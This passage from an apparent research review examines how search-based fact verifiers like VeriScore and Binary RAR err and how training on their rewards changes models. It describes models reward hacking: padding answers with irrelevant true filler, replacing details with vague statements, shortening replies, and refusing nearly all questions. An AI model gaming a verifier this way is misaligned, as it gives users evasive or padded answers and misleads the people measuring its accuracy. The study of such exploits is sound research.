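| A mistake by the verifier | 235 | 39% |
| A departure from the guideline that came from another source | 50 | 8% |
| A mismatch between guideline versions | 37 | 6% |

VeriScore rejects any claim that lacks support, whereas this verifier flagged a claim only when it found a contradiction in a small collection of trustworthy text. Even so, more than half of its flags did not mark a genuine error. These false flags mattered because the system asked a model to rewrite whatever the verifier flagged, and 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers came from that rewriting.

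Its acceptances looked much better. An internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts, and the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%. But a single run of the system caught only 36–41% of the genuine errors. Both figures are possible because most of the claims were correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a verifier flags 20 of them along with 20 true ones. Half of its flags are right, and 97% of the claims it accepts are true. Yet it has accepted 30 of the 50 false claims, a false acceptance rate of 60%, and rejected only 20 of the 950 true ones, about 2%. A verifier's accuracy on the claims it accepts is therefore a poor guide to how often it would catch an assistant holding on to a mistake.

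Reviewers' statements about scientific papers seem to be even harder to verify. *Peerify* (2026) tested verifiers on 300 hand-labeled statements of this kind, and none scored above 0.38 when given the full context or above 0.34 when it had to retrieve the evidence. The test uses four labels, so these scores aren't comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts. The results are still relevant because a reviewer's criticism resembles a user's objection more than a line from a biography does, and it often concerns what a text fails to show.

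None of these audits covers legal claims, and they provide little evidence about languages other than English. Amatya and colleagues used only English test sets, and Rajendhran and colleagues did not separately analyse the few non-English responses in their data. Error rates could be quite different for subjects with fewer web pages.

### Repeated runs and different evidence

Unlike a unit test, VeriScore can give an unchanged answer different scores on different runs, because the claims it extracts can vary. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses. If one run combined the claims about Bruch's conducting and Königslow's solo in 1866, the combined claim would fail, and factual precision would drop from 4/6 to 3/5.

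GRPO can turn such an accident into a strong training signal. Suppose the model writes four equally good replies. Three score 67%, and the fourth scores 60% only because of how the verifier split it into claims. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the fourth reply gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a reply that caved would get in a group where the other three held the claim.

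Verdicts also depend on which model gives them, even when there is a gold answer. Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with an open model instead of GPT-4o, and up to a third of the grades changed. Changing the prompt wording can have a similar effect. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, GPT-4o without tools matched 63% of the reference labels for long factual answers with one prompt and 78% with another.

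In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues had a second, independent verifier judge 906 decisions again, and the two agreed on whether to flag a claim in 74.2% of cases. Three runs of a verifier together caught 71–80% of the genuine errors, about twice as many as one run, but this takes three times as much computing. Counting a claim as wrong if any run flags it also keeps the false alarms from all three.

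The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Average precision fell from 35% to 14% for the untrained model and by about twenty points for the other models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported, and nearly every claim they supported also had support on the web. Two models moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking.

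*FactAlign* reports a much smaller effect from a similar substitution. When SAFE used passages from Wikipedia instead of Google results, its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original counts, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. These correlations show only that the same answers tended to get high counts, so all the counts could still have fallen. The *FactAlign* version could also draw on articles other than the subject's own, which helps, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the film's article confirms but Flaherty's doesn't.

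### True but poorly documented claims

A search-based verifier works best on statements that an encyclopedia would contain. Song and colleagues examined 80 of VeriScore's verdicts and found that the accepted claims read like encyclopedia entries and closely matched the wording or meaning of a search result. None of the rejected claims had direct evidence against it. One was that before the Meiji era, Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and the researchers could neither confirm nor refute the claim after searching extensively themselves.

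Verifiers also reject some true claims when the evidence is easy to find. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it, but SAFE reads only the snippets that Google returns, and these described him as an actor and listed films. Zhao and colleagues' verifier read the article and accepted the claim. It makes one Google search per claim where SAFE makes five, so its gain comes from reading longer passages. SAFE's additional searches often returned the same pages. Zhao and colleagues' verifier costs $0.07 per response against $0.49 for SAFE, and takes 7 minutes instead of 29 when neither runs its steps in parallel.

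Evidence scattered through technical papers costs more to find. DeepFact-Eval rejected 12% of the supported sentences, compared with VeriScore's 63%, but it costs $1.16 per claim. At that price, checking just one disputed claim in each of the 16,000 replies from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training run would cost about $18,600. A trainer could save money by using the expensive verifier only on claims that the cheap one rejects, but this wouldn't catch false claims that the cheap one accepts. Deeper searching also doesn't always improve accuracy. With a larger search budget, GPT-Researcher's cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

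### Claims that have changed over time

The European Society of Cardiology replaced its 2020 guideline on atrial fibrillation in 2024. A model that learned mostly from older text may still call the 2020 edition, or any single recommendation in it, current, and it will find many pages that support this. Masimov and colleagues therefore chose recent guidelines for their study and listed the 37 version mismatches separately from genuine errors. Whether a verifier should reject an outdated claim depends on the question. A doctor asking what to prescribe today needs the new recommendation, but the old one is correct for someone asking why a patient received a certain drug in 2021.

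A verifier's evidence can also be out of date. For the comparison with web search, Amatya and colleagues used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which cannot confirm later events. If a user objects that a fact is no longer true, a verifier that relies on old pages will still mark the assistant's claim as correct. Live search avoids this problem, but a claim may pass in one week of training and fail in the next as pages change.

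Better filtering of the evidence did not remove most of the false alarms in the cardiology study. Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines, including filters that limited the search to the right guideline or section. Across the four, 44.7% to 50.6% of flags marked real errors. For questions about the present, a trainer could instead store a date with each claim and source and drop any training example whose evidence predates the latest known change, though this works only if someone knows that a change has occurred.

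### Claims on which sources disagree

Search results rarely conflict directly over the claims in ordinary answers. In the sample of 320 claims that Song and colleagues gave to annotators, only 7 had some search results that supported a part of the claim and others that contradicted it. Conflicts should be more common among claims that users dispute, because people are more likely to dispute a date, for example, if they have seen a different one somewhere.

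Rajendhran and colleagues found that a search sometimes returns passages that support a claim and others that contradict it, and that this can flip VeriFastScore's label. Some of these conflicts are only apparent. For example, a page about the film *City of Men* may seem to contradict a correct statement about the television series of the same name. Other conflicts are real, as when medical bodies make different recommendations. The 50 flags in the cardiology study that Masimov and colleagues attributed to other sources show that a verifier with a single authority marks the other position as an error.

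An "undecided" verdict would be more accurate than forcing such claims into "supported" or "unsupported", but it has drawbacks. Song and colleagues found that language models did worse when choosing among "supported", "contradicted" and "inconclusive" than when choosing between two labels. A trainer who dropped every inconclusive claim from their sample would also lose 42% of it. Of the remaining claims, 95% would be supported, leaving very few mistakes for the assistant to learn to withdraw. The trainer would have to find or write more false claims to restore the balance.

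Experts can settle some of the undecided cases. In *DeepFact*, a verifier that disagrees with the current label must submit its evidence, and an expert decides whether it makes a stronger case than the existing one. The label can change again if a later verifier finds better evidence. Building the set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. Most of this went into the first round of labelling, and the number of test claims needing expert attention fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last. This much work is practical for a fixed test set, or for a few hundred claims used to measure a verifier's errors, but not for every new claim a model produces during training.

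### False and planted pages

The audits described so far could not detect when a verifier had relied on false information from a website. Amatya and colleagues told their annotators to judge each claim only by the evidence shown. If a search result wrongly named Ferdinand David as the soloist at the concerto's first performance, and the verifier accepted the claim on that basis, the annotators would have confirmed its verdict.

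Testing for this requires a second set of evidence that researchers know is clean. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) uses such a set to test systems that answer questions from retrieved text and images, some of which have been altered to include false details, such as a wrong year, place, role or name. A judge compares every claim in the answer with the trusted evidence. According to the paper, a score for the whole answer can hide these errors, because an answer with one altered detail still matches the topic. Checking each claim is more likely to catch them. This favours verifiers that judge claims separately, provided the evidence they consult is not contaminated.

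Verifiers are probably most likely to support false claims when the subject is poorly documented. If a page names the wrong composer for a famous concerto, thousands of other pages name the right one, and VeriScore is supposed to withhold support if any search result contradicts the claim. But a page that names the wrong soloist for a performance in 1866 might be the only result that mentions the soloist. A user who objects to the assistant's answer may have found the mistake online, and a search for the user's version is then likely to return the same page.

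Accurate pages can still mislead a verifier. SAFE rejected the correct claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning a page that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations", a total for awards of all kinds, next to a heading about the Academy Awards, and SAFE took the 50 to be Academy Award nominations. Because the same ambiguous line came up repeatedly, it looked like consistent evidence. A verifier should therefore count copies of the same text as one source, although copies are hard to recognise when websites rephrase each other.

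Giving more weight to trusted sources offers some protection. Zhao and colleagues' verifier accepts whatever Wikipedia supports and searches the web only for the rest. This protects true claims that Wikipedia covers from misleading search results, but a planted web page could still get a false claim accepted. Accepting only what Wikipedia supports would prevent that but, judging by Amatya and colleagues' comparison, would also reject about three-fifths of the claims that web search supports. The cardiology guidelines were more trustworthy than either source, but GPT-4.1-mini still misjudged 235 of the claims it flagged against them.

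## Training experiments that reward verified accuracy

Verifiers accept some false claims and reject some true ones, but training on their verdicts can still improve a model. Several research groups have tried this, and most report more accurate answers, often after the model had first found an easier way to score well. These experiments all score answers to questions, and none includes a user who objects. They therefore show whether this training can reduce a model's false claims, but not whether it can teach the model when to hold a claim and when to withdraw it.

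### Ranking answers before training

The earliest experiments ran the verifier once, before training began. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored every answer with FActScore, paired the answers to each prompt, and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one and needs no separate reward model. The resulting model, FactTune, had a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama-2-chat, a model of the same size trained on human preferences, and a 40% lower one on medical questions. They also tried ranking answers without a search, by how consistent the model's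 answers were when it was asked about each claim 20 times. Only the FActScore ranking both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of wrong ones on both tasks.

Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can backfire if it could not have written them itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* with a small Llama model whose biographies had a FActScore of 39.1. When the model could read retrieved passages, its score rose to 55.4. After they used DPO to train it to prefer those biographies to its own, its score without the passages fell to 23.5. When they instead trained it on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, its score rose to 41.6. They attribute the drop to pushing the model to state facts it does not know, which teaches it to make facts up. The same could happen when a model's claim is challenged. Rewarding it for changing Tchaikovsky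 to Bruch should work if it already partly knows the answer, but training it to imitate corrections it could not have produced may teach it to invent new ones.

FLAME applies the ranking to general instructions. A language model first picks out the prompts that call for facts, and the verifier ranks answers only to those. The other prompts use ordinary preference pairs, so that fiction isn't penalized for being untrue. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this raised the FActScore of biographies by 5.6 points over standard training, and on general instructions a judge preferred FLAME's replies 51.2% of the time. *FactAlign* extends training to single sentences, using a method that needs only a good or bad label for each one instead of a pair to compare.

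### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

As a model trains, its answers become less like those collected before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore ran the verifier during training, on answers the model had just written. They had noticed that reasoning models, which train heavily on mathematics and code, were less accurate on long factual answers than similar models without that training, so reliable automatic rewards in one field evidently don't guarantee accuracy in another. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7% precision on six sets of questions, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

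The experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model wrote 7,000 questions that resembled those of real users but required factual knowledge. For 3,000 of them, the 8B model wrote ten answers with reasoning and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision according to VeriScore. It then trained on the other 4,000 with GRPO. With *S* supported claims out of *T*, the reward was

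reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ × *B*

where *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format got −1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small accidental differences between VeriScore's ratings have only a small effect.

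The third term exists because of answers like the early one about Leon Wildes, in which the model admitted that it had few details about him and turned to immigration law. If that answer contained one supported claim about Wildes and twenty about the law, the first term would be 21/22, or 0.95. An answer that stayed on Wildes and made ten claims, six of them supported, would get 6/11, or 0.55.

The table gives averages over the six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

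| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

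The model trained for precision and detail has the highest VeriScore precision of these, but its answers did worst in GPT-4o's judgments. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The detail term may not be the only cause, because at λ = 0.01 a rise from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Part of the difference between the models trained with and without the detail term may be chance.

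Rewarding relevance brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. But a bonus of 0.1 works only when the model knows its subject. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims have support, the first term is 0.73. Adding ten irrelevant true claims would raise it to 0.78, a gain of 0.05, which is less than the bonus the answer would lose. For Wildes, the bonus would raise the genuine attempt from 0.55 to 0.65, still far below 0.95.

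Short replies have the same weakness, and replies to a challenge are often short. If a user doubts that Bruch wrote the concerto, the reply "Max Bruch wrote it" scores 1/2 on the first term, or 0.6 with the bonus. A reply that gives in and credits Brahms but adds four true facts about the concerto scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on answers ranked by precision, without regard to relevance. It reached 67.8% precision, but its win rate fell to 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for GRPO with the relevance bonus. GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two-thirds of the gap seems to come from the bonus and one-third from training on fresh answers.

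The experiment used VeriScore both to train the models and to measure the results, though with different language models running it in each role. No human checked the answers. A model can also raise its measured precision by leaving out true statements that VeriScore tends to reject, because VeriScore rejects many claims that its own search results support. The 23-point rise may therefore overstate how much more truthful the answers became.

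The training also affected how the model reasoned. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it relied more on summarising, explaining and comparing than on the self-checking and correction typical of mathematical reasoning. A user's challenge calls for rechecking, which a reward for first answers may do little to encourage.

### One verdict for the whole reply

Chen, Asai and colleagues thought that partial credit was what made these exploits possible. Under Binary RAR, a single contradiction therefore costs a reply the whole reward. They trained two of Alibaba's reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real users' prompts, and compared Binary RAR with other rewards. These are the results for the larger model:

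| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to everyday instructions over those of a reference model. Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate, probably because errors had little effect on the rating. In one example, correcting a factual mistake raised it by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A trainer who combines a factual reward with a general one can't rely on the general one to penalize a polite, well-written reply that gives up a correct claim when challenged.

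Training with the VeriScore reward removed nearly as many errors from long answers as training with Binary RAR, but the model's AlpacaEval score dropped by more than 12 points. The model had learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace details with broad, trivially true statements. This version of the reward apparently lacked the relevance bonus, and the decline resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw when they rewarded precision alone. The comparison suggests that Binary RAR works without a relevance bonus, but it doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than a VeriScore reward that includes one.

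Binary RAR made biographies shorter, mostly by removing errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

For short questions, the improvement came from abstention. The tests told the model to answer "I don't know" when it was uncertain. PopQA asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The published rates imply these results for every 100 questions:

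| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA after training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA before training | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA after training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA, the model avoided 44 wrong answers and lost about 2 right ones. When the test required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. The training had taught it which answers to withhold, but not how to get more questions right. When challenged, such a model might withdraw a wrong claim more readily, but it would be no better at finding the right one.

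The model didn't abstain on every question, even though "I don't know" always earns the full reward, largely because of the KL penalty. With β = 0.001, as in this run, the ideal solution to the training objective practically eliminates wrong answers but keeps right answers and abstentions in their original ratio. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 8% of the time, and otherwise abstains would end up answering correctly 98% of the time and abstaining 2%. One that starts at 5% right, 90% wrong and 5% abstaining would end up abstaining half the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the trained model did abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

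The same calculation suggests that this reward wouldn't correct a model that usually backs down when a user objects, because "Bruch wrote it" and "I'm not sure who wrote it" both earn 1.

The penalty also has to be strong enough. In a separate test with β = 0.001, the model learned to write very short replies with little to contradict, and its AlpacaEval results got worse. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The right setting seems to vary by model, since Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for the main run of Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. They also stopped training if performance fell by more than 10% on any of ten general tests. Because they report results on those same tests, the figures probably slightly overstate how well the models kept their general abilities.

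Binary RAR, the version of the reward that worked, judged the entire reply and gave no partial credit, and three variants show that these features matter. One gave a reward of 1 to any reply with a VeriScore above 0.5, but it remained sensitive to style. Another measured the share of claims that were not contradicted, and the model responded with correct but less relevant statements. A third had the verifier rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the model learned which styles the verifier rated higher. Neither a passing threshold nor a check for contradictions was enough by itself.

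### Moving the verifier out of the training loop

Searching during training is slow and lets the model discover what the verifier will accept. Two methods do the searching beforehand. One is KLCF, from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The starting model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims in those answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for that question. A small model trained on both the supported and refuted claims estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true.

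During GRPO, the reward combines three main scores: the share of all checklist items that an answer states correctly, the share it gets right among the items it addresses, and the small model's average truth estimate. Smaller terms cover style, format and length. Scoring one answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore, when both ran their steps in parallel. The preparation took 20 hours, but later runs can reuse it.

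Without the checklist, this reward made the model cautious in the familiar way. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the truth estimates alone, and its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. But its recall on one set of long questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and a judge preferred its LongFact answers to the starting model's only 36.8% of the time. When the two checklist scores made up half of the main reward, recall was 0.68 and the win rate was 94.6%. FActScore was then 61.2%, lower than with the truth estimates alone but still well above the starting model's score.

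Li and colleagues also used FActScore as the reward for another 14B model. Its score rose from 48.7% to 57.6%, but its win rate on LongFact was only 29.6%. When they added a reward for the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen the opposite effect when they rewarded detail. Perhaps a terse model improves when it is rewarded for saying more, whereas one that already writes at length adds filler.

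A checklist would catch some caving. If it includes "Max Bruch wrote the concerto", a reply that credits Brahms contradicts it, and true remarks about other subjects get no credit from it. But the checklist can contain only facts that appeared in at least one of the starting model's eight attempts. If a user correctly names Königslow as the first soloist and none of those attempts did, the reward depends on the small model's guess.

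*Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore to prepare examples for the model to imitate. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a threshold on the result determines whether the step is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. It has less opportunity to exploit the verifier because it never receives a score to maximise. However, it learns to reproduce the verifier's mistakes in its own labels.

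This training raised VeriScore's F1 from 61.5% to 71.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 65.6% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also trained both models with the two online rewards, the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR. Each brought the Llama model to about 68%, but neither noticeably changed the score of Qwen3-8B, which ended at 65.2% and 65.8%.

The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the one Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for the same model. Their average claim counts for biographies would imply an increase in F1 from about 35% to 51% if 20 supported claims earned full recall. In *Only Say What You Know*, Binary RAR moved F1 on biographies from 39.9% to 40.1%. The two studies used different verifiers to measure the outcome, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The benefit may depend on training details that a second team could easily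 change by accident.

### A reproduction that found little improvement

To test how well such results hold up, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO), *KnowRL* (2025), and FAITH. The last two were designed for short questions with gold answers. KnowRL also checks the facts in a model's reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and sets the reward accordingly. The team did not include Binary RAR.

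Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method's published results and could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME produced more accurate biographies than standard training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and its win rate on general instructions was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. Over 190 prompts, the published FactAlign model made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 for its starting model, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5. But when they retrained FactAlign on a smaller model, without the general examples included in the original training, F1 fell.

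They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same tests. Alpaca-Fact contains factual requests from ordinary users, and the last column covers short questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | Precision, biographies | Supported claims per biography | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Right on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
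| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 17.0% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it had learned from short gold answers and wrote biographies of about three words. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points of F1 on biographies when the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, but this gain was no longer statistically significant when they changed the number of claims needed for full recall.

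KnowRL shows how a reward can encourage refusal even when a gold answer determines correctness. In the version that Amatya and colleagues tested, a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. Answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 3*p* − 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below two-thirds. In four of their training runs, the model came to refuse at least 97% of questions. A run that began with supervised examples and used a lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%. The model that KnowRL's developers published, however, refused 93% of 500 short questions, up from 10% before training. Its right answers fell from nine to two, but its official accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excludes refused questions.

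Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. These examples come from a first run without the relevance bonus, but the bonus is too small to have changed the outcome. They independently confirm the Leon Wildes problem.

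The 36% doesn't show that the reward taught the model to write filler, though. Other methods that gave long answers produced filler in up to 46% of biographies, and the language model that labelled claims as irrelevant was often wrong. Stronger evidence is that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, so more training on it could have made the problem worse.

The reproduction is limited evidence about FactGRPO's accuracy because its training was short. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained each method only once, using adapters (small sets of added parameters) instead of training the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had barely begun to learn what the verifier rewards. FactGRPO's large drop on TruthfulQA came from the earlier supervised stage, after which the model already scored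 only 23.6%. On SimpleQA, another set of short questions, that stage roughly halved the share of questions the model declined and raised its wrong answers from 15% to 53%. The verifier's reward caused little of these losses and did little to reverse them.

Other groups that trained for longer mostly found an improvement. The table lists results for rewards based on the share of supported claims. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

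| Study | Starting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama, 8B | Precision | 45.0% | 68.1% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | Precision | 38.1% | 59.4% |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | FActScore | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama, 8B | F1 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3, 8B | F1 | 65.6% | 65.2% |
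| Amatya and colleagues | Llama, 8B | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 34.2% |

The result from Chen, Asai and colleagues is especially useful evidence because VeriScore competed with their own method, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. Their result makes it unlikely that the gain reported by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues came only from the latter group's set-up. A verifier's reward can probably reduce unsupported claims considerably, but the size of the reduction varies so much that the published figures may not hold for another model.

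### Exploits and attempted remedies

Several of the remedies for reward hacking added a second signal, such as a preference judgment or a checklist, so they depend on that signal being reliable. The others changed how the verifier's judgments became a reward or how the model trained on that reward.

| What the model learned to do | What encouraged it | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State true facts about a related subject | Rewarding precision alone (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) | A bonus of 0.1 for beating a reference answer | Win rate of 54.4% instead of 43.5%, but the bonus is too small when the model knows little |
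| Pad answers with general facts | A large reward for detail (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) | Reducing its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 | Win rate of 51.8% instead of 45.7%, with fewer supported claims |
| Write shorter answers | DPO pairs in which the more precise answer was usually shorter (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) | Pairing answers of similar length | Answers kept their detail, but the win rate was only 37.8% |
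| Replace details with broad statements | VeriScore as the reward (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | One pass-or-fail verdict on the whole reply | AlpacaEval score of 53.9 instead of 42.2 |
| Write very short replies | Binary RAR with a weak KL penalty (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | Raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 | Replies stayed informative |
| State only a few safe facts | Truth estimates alone (Li and colleagues) | Credit for covering a checklist | Recall of 0.68 instead of 0.37, but FActScore of 61.2% instead of 69.6% |
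| Refuse nearly every question | More reward for refusing than for a wrong answer (Amatya and colleagues, testing KnowRL) | Supervised examples first and a lower learning rate | Refusals near 0.2% in their run, but 93% in the published model |

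## What a model learns from a verifier that makes mistakes

Several of the training runs with factual rewards used the same kind of verifier to train the model and to measure its accuracy. Researchers can separate a model's progress from its verifier's mistakes more easily on tasks with known answers, because they can train the model with a faulty checker and grade it with a reliable one. Most of these experiments use arithmetic, programming or logic, and none trains a model to answer a user's objection, so the results apply only partly to factual disputes.

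### Two error rates and the gap between them

Suppose that a verifier passes correct replies with probability *t* and incorrect ones with probability *f*. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, correct replies earn *t* on average and incorrect replies earn *f*. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

*J* = *t* − *f*

The sign of *J* matters because GRPO compares each reply with the rest of its group. If a share *p* of the replies is incorrect, the average reward is *t*(1 − *p*) + *fp*, which equals *t* − *Jp*. On average, correct replies score *Jp* above this and incorrect ones score *J*(1 − *p*) below it. As long as *J* is positive, training makes correct replies more likely on average, even though some verdicts are wrong.

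In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore passed 81% of the supported claims and 7% of the unsupported ones. Suppose it checks one reply that correctly keeps Bruch as the composer and one that wrongly switches to Brahms, and errs at those rates independently. It would pass the correct reply and reject the wrong one 75% of the time, and do the reverse 1% of the time. Otherwise both replies would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

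The error rates from the earlier audits give these gaps:

| Verifier and material | *t* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, biographies and other factual answers | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| VeriScore, research reports | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| SAFE, research reports | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher, research reports | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, research reports | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

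All of them are positive, so in theory even the worst of these verifiers could train a model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast this would happen under GRPO. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct reply and one kind of incorrect reply, the share of incorrect replies changes at the rate

−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero. If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards one, and if *J* is zero, nothing systematic happens. Errors therefore affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. With *J* at 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. By the same rule, VeriScore's 0.14 on research reports would require about seven times as many.

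To test the prediction, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code and added artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory also implies that a model that always caves would keep caving even with a perfect verifier, because *p* starts at one and stays there.

False rejections also slow the last stage of training. They make the share of incorrect replies eventually shrink in proportion to 1/time instead of 1/time². This is a problem for search-backed verifiers, most of which reject many true claims.

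Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with random errors in the reward, and gave some runs more computing power by sampling more replies per question. The extra computing power did not close the gap in accuracy between models trained on faulty and clean rewards, and false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. This does not quite test the theory, which predicts that a model will catch up after more training steps, but it suggests that a trainer can't rely on extra computing power to make up for a poor verifier.

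A trainer could instead try to correct for the verifier's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small language model rechecks a random sample of rejected replies during training to keep a running estimate of the false rejection rate. The same method could work for claims that VeriScore rejects. If the false acceptance rate is also known, a trainer could replace each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *t* and *f* are the fractions of correct and incorrect replies that the verifier accepts. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct replies and 0 for incorrect ones. Under GRPO, however, the correction has no effect if the error rates are the same for every reply, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels it.

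### Errors that depend on the question and the reply

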